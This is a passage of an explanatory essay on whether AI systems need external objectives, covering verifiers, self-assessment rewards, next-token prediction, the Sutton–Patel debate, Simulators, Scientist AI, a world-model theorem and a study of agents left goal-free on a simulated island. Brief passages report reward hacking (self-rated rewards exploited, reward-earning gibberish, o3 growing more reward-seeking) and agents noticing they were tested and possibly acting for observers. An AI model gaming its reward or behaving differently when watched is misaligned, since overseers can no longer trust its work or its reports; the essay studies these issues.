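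That criterion covers only correctness. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture, so a model that earned 1 for every accepted proof could do very well by proving only trivial sums. Something else has to determine which problems are worth solving. In AlphaProof it was mostly the choice of human problems, and in Absolute Zero it is the reward for difficulty, an intrinsic reward much like those for curiosity. A verifier is therefore an external objective only in a limited sense, because it checks whether an answer is right but doesn't give the system a goal. It also doesn't determine what the trained model pursues, which could be true theorems or simply proofs that the verifier accepts.

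This also means people don't have to specify an objective for every task. One set of logical rules covers an enormous range of mathematics, and one compiler can check any program in its language. A model can also write its own unit tests and have a computer run them. The test results still don't depend on the model's beliefs, but if the model has misinterpreted the program's purpose, its tests will probably contain the same error.

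### Tasks without a verifier

No program can check whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is worth ten years of work. Majority vote is hard to apply too, because two good essays never match word for word. *G-Zero* (2026) tries to train models on such tasks without outside feedback. One part of the system looks for questions that the model handles badly and writes hints for them, and another part learns to answer without the hints as well as it would with them. The reward depends on how difficult the question is and how informative the hint is. *G-Zero* concludes that models can improve using internal feedback alone. That is plausible for knowledge that the model has but rarely uses. But a hint can change an answer a great deal and still be wrong, and the system would have no way to detect the error.

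*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) instead takes the reward from a second model of a different family. The second model can catch errors that only the first makes. It is less likely to catch errors that both learned from the same kind of text, which are the ones that would push many updates in the same direction.

For tasks where the result eventually becomes visible, a system can combine its own judgement with reward from the environment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, trained agents on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, all in simulation. The environment normally gives a reward of 1 for success and nothing before the end. At each step, the agent also writes a short assessment of how the task is going, and a program turns it into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total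 is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the assessment at step $t$, and λ changes during training. The effect of the agent's assessments depended heavily on when they began to count as reward. With a small Qwen model, the results on the shopping tasks were:

| Use of the agent's own assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| To guide its actions only | 49.2% |
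| Also as reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Also as reward, phased in from step 40 | 53.2% |
| Also as reward, phased in from step 40 and out from step 70 | 56.3% |

Early in training, the agent is a poor judge of its own progress, so rewarding its assessments reinforces bad judgements. Later the assessments are more accurate, but rewarding them can still conflict with the real task. Over a 15-step shopping attempt with λ at 1, an agent that rated every step as positive and bought the wrong thing would earn 1.5, while one that rated every step as neutral and bought the right thing would earn 1. Phasing out the internal reward removes this incentive, so by the end of training the agent is rewarded only for the purchase.

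## Learning by prediction, and agents given no task

A language model first learns to predict text written by people, before it receives any reward for its answers. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage, called pretraining. If prediction alone could make a system generally intelligent, the system would need no internal or external reward for its actions.

### Next-token prediction

At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, which is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

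$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The squirrel buried a nut." The model's loss on the word "nut" is 0.69 if it gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave it only 0.05.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. A model that predicts these proportions has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% has an average loss of 2.11. So even a model that could work out the right answer gets a lower loss by giving the wrong one a probability of 70%.

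The loss is an external objective for the training process, because people wrote the text the model is scored against, but it isn't a goal about the world. The model's predictions don't change the next word of the training text, so training never favours a prediction for its effects. A chess program's moves, by contrast, change the positions it will face. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a language model's goal. Sutton replied that it couldn't be, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

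Training on fixed text gives a model no feedback about what its own outputs cause, even though those outputs have effects once people use the model. For example, it may write a command that deletes a file.

### The case against prediction

"Reward is enough", by Silver, Sutton and their co-authors, accepts that prediction helps an agent understand its experience, but argues that it provides no principle for choosing actions. A squirrel might predict perfectly that one path leads to acorns and another to a fox, but it can't choose a path from these predictions alone.

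A language model avoids this by imitation, since it can write what a person would probably have written. Silver and colleagues reply that imitation is limited by its data. For example, even a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They accept that a learner can generalise beyond its data, but expect it to do so imperfectly in a complicated world, where an agent has to test and correct its ideas.

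In the interview, Sutton said that an agent needs a policy, a value function, a world model, and perception to work out what situation it is in. Sutton said the agent learns the world model mostly by observing what happens, and that reward is only a small part of what the model covers. So Sutton's design also relies heavily on prediction. Sutton's own, more specific criticism of language models is that they predict what a person would say instead of what will happen if they act. In Sutton's view, they also don't learn from surprises, because an unexpected reply leaves the network unchanged.

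Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if someone asks it to, and can notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is failing. Sutton is right that neither ability changes the network's parameters. But a model can use new information in its context, so fixed parameters don't prevent it from adapting during a task. It is harder to say how much a model can learn this way over weeks or years.

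According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is an opinion, since nobody has a way to measure shares of intelligence. Sutton and Javed also hold that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent can't learn everything in advance and must keep updating what it knows.

Oak Lab, the Toronto laboratory they started in July, aims to build agents that do this. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's argument that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. The recent proofs of open mathematical problems suggest that it can make discoveries, but they partly support his claim about evaluation, because a proof checker evaluated the outputs.

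The company shares its name with OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), a design that Sutton presented in 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns continually in every component and keeps creating more abstract ways to describe situations and actions. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports from a July talk that the agent would set its own subproblems by learning how to bring about each important feature of its situation. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that agents should also measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward, much as a baby drops a toy when there is nothing more to learn from it.

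In OaK, Sutton's alternative to prediction, someone would still choose the main reward, but the agent would set many of its intermediate goals and partly reward itself for learning. Sutton admits nobody can build OaK yet, and thinks general intelligence may be 5, 10 or 20 years away.

### Does imitation get in the way?

In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that prediction training leaves a model worse at learning to reason later. They argue that the model ends up in a local optimum, a state that no small change improves although much better ones exist. For example, a model that reads many sums such as "5 + 3 = 8" can lower its loss by learning that "=" usually follows the second number, without learning to add. Reinforcement learning then starts from these shallow patterns.

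They tested six language models on simple tasks in two deliberately awkward programming languages. The prompts explained each language in full, but average accuracy was only 12% in one and 29% in the other, Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, did much better than the others in the harder language, but it still printed two-letter words correctly only 65.5% of the time and sorted five-item lists correctly 1% of the time. It had no such advantage in Befunge. With ten examples in the prompt, o1 printed words correctly 93% of the time and GPT-4o did so every time, but neither model solved any of the Fibonacci or factorial tasks.

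These models are now old, and the results show poor transfer but don't establish that prediction training caused it. Han and colleagues' experiment with Go on a small board is a better test of the cause. One program learned from scratch by reward. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 human players, and some of these then learned from reward, with a penalty for moving away from the policy they had learned by imitation.

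| Opponent | Wins by the program trained only on reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reward with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then reward with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

The penalty seems to explain much of the difference. As with majority vote, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a rewarded choice by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose people find a winning move once in a thousand games. With β = 0.5, the best policy plays it less than 1% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it plays it about 96% of the time. Han and colleagues agree that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same policy. They think language models need the penalty because without it the models learn to write gibberish that earns reward. So the weaker the penalty developers can safely use, the less imitation holds a language model back.

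In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies that imitation makes learning from reward possible. He compares imitation to fossil fuels, which won't last but which people needed before they could build solar panels. AlphaZero played better than AlphaGo, which had started from human games, but AlphaGo was already superhuman. Reinforcement learning has since trained language models to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications, and Patel argues that no one could have trained them to do this from scratch.

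Han and colleagues concede much of this. They call reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in ordinary language because there are about 40,000 tokens to choose from, which makes about $10^{46}$ possible answers of only ten tokens. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens and moving to language gradually.

Patel also describes imitation as very short reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for guessing one token correctly. If the reward were 1 for guessing the next token $x$ and 0 otherwise, the policy gradient would be $p_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. Next-token training follows the same direction for that token, but without the factor $p_\theta(x)$. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, it would need about a thousand guesses to earn one reward, whereas in next-token training the training text supplies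 the right token immediately. Prediction is therefore much better at teaching a model things it would hardly ever try. But the reward in Patel's version covers only the next token, so it can't teach the model to choose a token for its effect a hundred steps later.

Imitation seems useful as a first stage of learning but inadequate as the only one. Patel agrees with Sutton that language models lack something important because they don't learn continually from their surroundings. A pass-or-fail reward at the end of a long task gives at most one bit of information, while an animal learns from everything it sees along the way.

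### Simulators and Scientist AI

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer known as janus, distinguishes a predictive model from the characters it produces. A model that has learned how every kind of text continues can continue text by a liar, a chess grandmaster or a patient teacher. To predict the grandmaster's moves accurately, it has to find good moves. Janus compares the distinction to the one between the laws of physics and the things that obey them. A squirrel wants nuts, for example, even though the laws of physics have no goals. Sutton could then be right that a predictor has no goal of its own, even if it can produce a character that pursues one.

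Whoever writes the prompt largely decides which character the model plays. But Silver and colleagues' point about data still applies. If the prompt is an introduction to a proof by the greatest mathematician of the year 2100, the most likely continuation may be what an ordinary science-fiction author would write.

The behavior of models before reinforcement learning fits this account fairly well. The base models that Zhang and colleagues trained improved mainly by following instructions better, so they apparently already had abilities that they didn't reliably apply to the task at hand. This also supports Silver and colleagues, since the models had knowledge but lacked a consistent principle for using it.

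The simulator account fits models less well after reinforcement learning. For example, o3 became more reward-seeking as its training went on. If a model acts as the same character in nearly every conversation, calling it a neutral simulator no longer helps us predict what it will do, even though one could still say that training had settled on a single character who cares about grades.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid this second stage. In 2025 he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Given the question that 70% of web pages get wrong, a Scientist AI should treat the pages as evidence about what people believe and estimate how likely each answer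 is to be true, rather than predict what people would write.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea. The 2025 proposal describes a design rather than a finished system, so it doesn't show how general such a system would be. Existing models partly support the proposal, because they have learned a great deal about the world from prediction alone. The o3 results also support Bengio's worry about rewarding models for what they do.

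It is less clear whether a system that never acts could do everything we expect of general intelligence. A Scientist AI could work out which experiment would be most informative, but a person would have to want the result and carry out the experiment. If someone instead wrote a program that repeatedly queried the AI for the action most likely to make money and then took that action, the AI and the program together would be an agent, with a goal set by the person who wrote the query.

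### What a capable agent must know

Knowledge of the world can exist without agency, but a capable agent can't do without such knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. Their theorem requires several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The rules never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
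- The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. Anyone who can question the agent's policy can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

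$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses choices between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a drinks machine delivers a can on 70% of presses. We ask the agent to press the button 100 times, aiming for either more than $k$ cans or at most $k$, and to show its choice by its first action. A capable agent will choose "more than" when $k$ is 50 and "at most" when $k$ is 90. If it switches when $k$ is about 70, we can infer that the machine delivers a can on about 70% of presses.

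For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error for this machine is at most about 7 percentage points. With goals of up to 11 steps, it could be 22 points. Longer goals tighten the bound so much that an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps would still contain a model accurate to within 7 points. For an event that happens 1% of the time, however, the bound at 101 steps is 1.5 points, so the agent's model could give the event a probability of zero.

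Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't have to contain a world model. They tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but a simplified version of the method still recovered fairly accurate world models, and these improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment and to less general agents.

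The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so an agent that meets its conditions must have learned a world model even if it learned only from reward. This weakens the contrast between learning from reward and learning to predict. We don't know whether today's language models meet the conditions, because nobody has measured their success on every goal of a given length in a world as open as ours.

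The theorem also doesn't show that having a world model is enough to be an agent. It starts with a capable agent and derives a model from it. Building an agent from an accurate model would require adding a goal and a planner to calculate how to reach it, since the model supplies neither. In the theorem, the agent is given each goal. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy contains the model's information, and that the agent may not use it to plan.

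### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what a capable model did when nobody gave it a goal. Thirteen agents were left alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no score. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, inside an ordinary coding assistant. Each had a simulated body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The island had hills, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

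Each session began with the single word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the island returned to its original state, and the agent lost its context but kept a folder of notes. One file in the folder described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

The agents found very different things to do. They stacked cubes into towers, climbed hills, played versions of basketball and bowling, and arranged cubes into constellations, and some rested. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire. Agent 12 never climbed onto a raised platform, but drew a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Agent 10 found that its record of 50 juggling catches had happened too quickly to be real, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

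The agents also experimented. Agent 9 discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes, and tested whether a block went higher when thrown in mid-jump than when thrown from the ground. It did, because the block kept the speed of the jump. Six agents found this technique, although Cloos and colleagues hadn't known that their simulator allowed it. A coding model had added it while writing the simulator's code.

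To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, the researchers gave each one four tasks, with an hour per task. They compared the results with those of thirteen identical agents that had never seen the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
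| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar to the others | Similar to the others |

The model's parameters never changed, so the differences had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting specific knowledge from three agents' notes and running each task five times. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, Agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Without its notes on mid-jump throws, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one. But it also got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

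Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had falsely written that it needed to throw blocks to build towers because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, told itself not to waste time on it, and never learned that this was wrong.

These results are a partial answer to Sutton. The agents noticed surprises, changed what they did and kept the lesson for later sessions, even though their network's parameters stayed fixed. But they learned only a few pages of tips about a small island, and false tips persisted for many hours. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can acquire entirely new abilities this way, which is what Sutton wants.

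### Where the activities came from

The file about being curious is unlikely to explain most of the agents' behaviour. The researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities, although five runs could miss a moderate effect.

The agents still had other encouragement. They had instructions to record techniques and mistakes in their notes, and a suggestion to mark each hypothesis with what would confirm or refute it, which is close to an instruction to experiment. The automatic message and the hourly resets also kept the agents going. In earlier trials without resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

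The choice of model made a large difference. Five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five that used Kimi K2.6 had the full instructions, including the file about curiosity, but did far fewer kinds of things than the Opus 4.7 agents. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes, and only one reported building a tower. An interesting world and an invitation to explore were therefore not enough to produce the Opus agents' behavior. The way developers trained Opus 4.7, or the coding assistant around it, must also have contributed.

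That training included a vast amount of human writing and many tasks that people set and scored. An agent that bowls with a rock and lays out Orion in cubes is drawing on human culture, as the simulator account would predict of a model told to continue as it likes. The experiment can't show that a system could become generally intelligent without external objectives, because its agents were already very capable when it began.

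It does show that a capable system can keep learning without an external reward signal or an assigned task, and that what it learns can help it meet an external criterion later. Nobody asked the agents on the island for a sailboat or a stricter juggling record, so their goals were their own in the sense that nobody else had chosen them. It is much less certain that they pursued these goals for their own sake. In early trials with weaker isolation, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. A model that tends to predict what graders reward might play because it predicts that an observer would like that.

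Cloos and colleagues compared 30 hours of free activity with no experience, so we don't know whether agents would have learned more from 30 hours of assigned tasks. They also didn't test a version of the model trained only to predict text. If that version explored the island as well as Opus 4.7 did, learning to predict would explain most of the exploration. If it wandered aimlessly or wrote stories about islands instead of exploring, the drive to find something to do probably came from later training, including training on tasks chosen by people.
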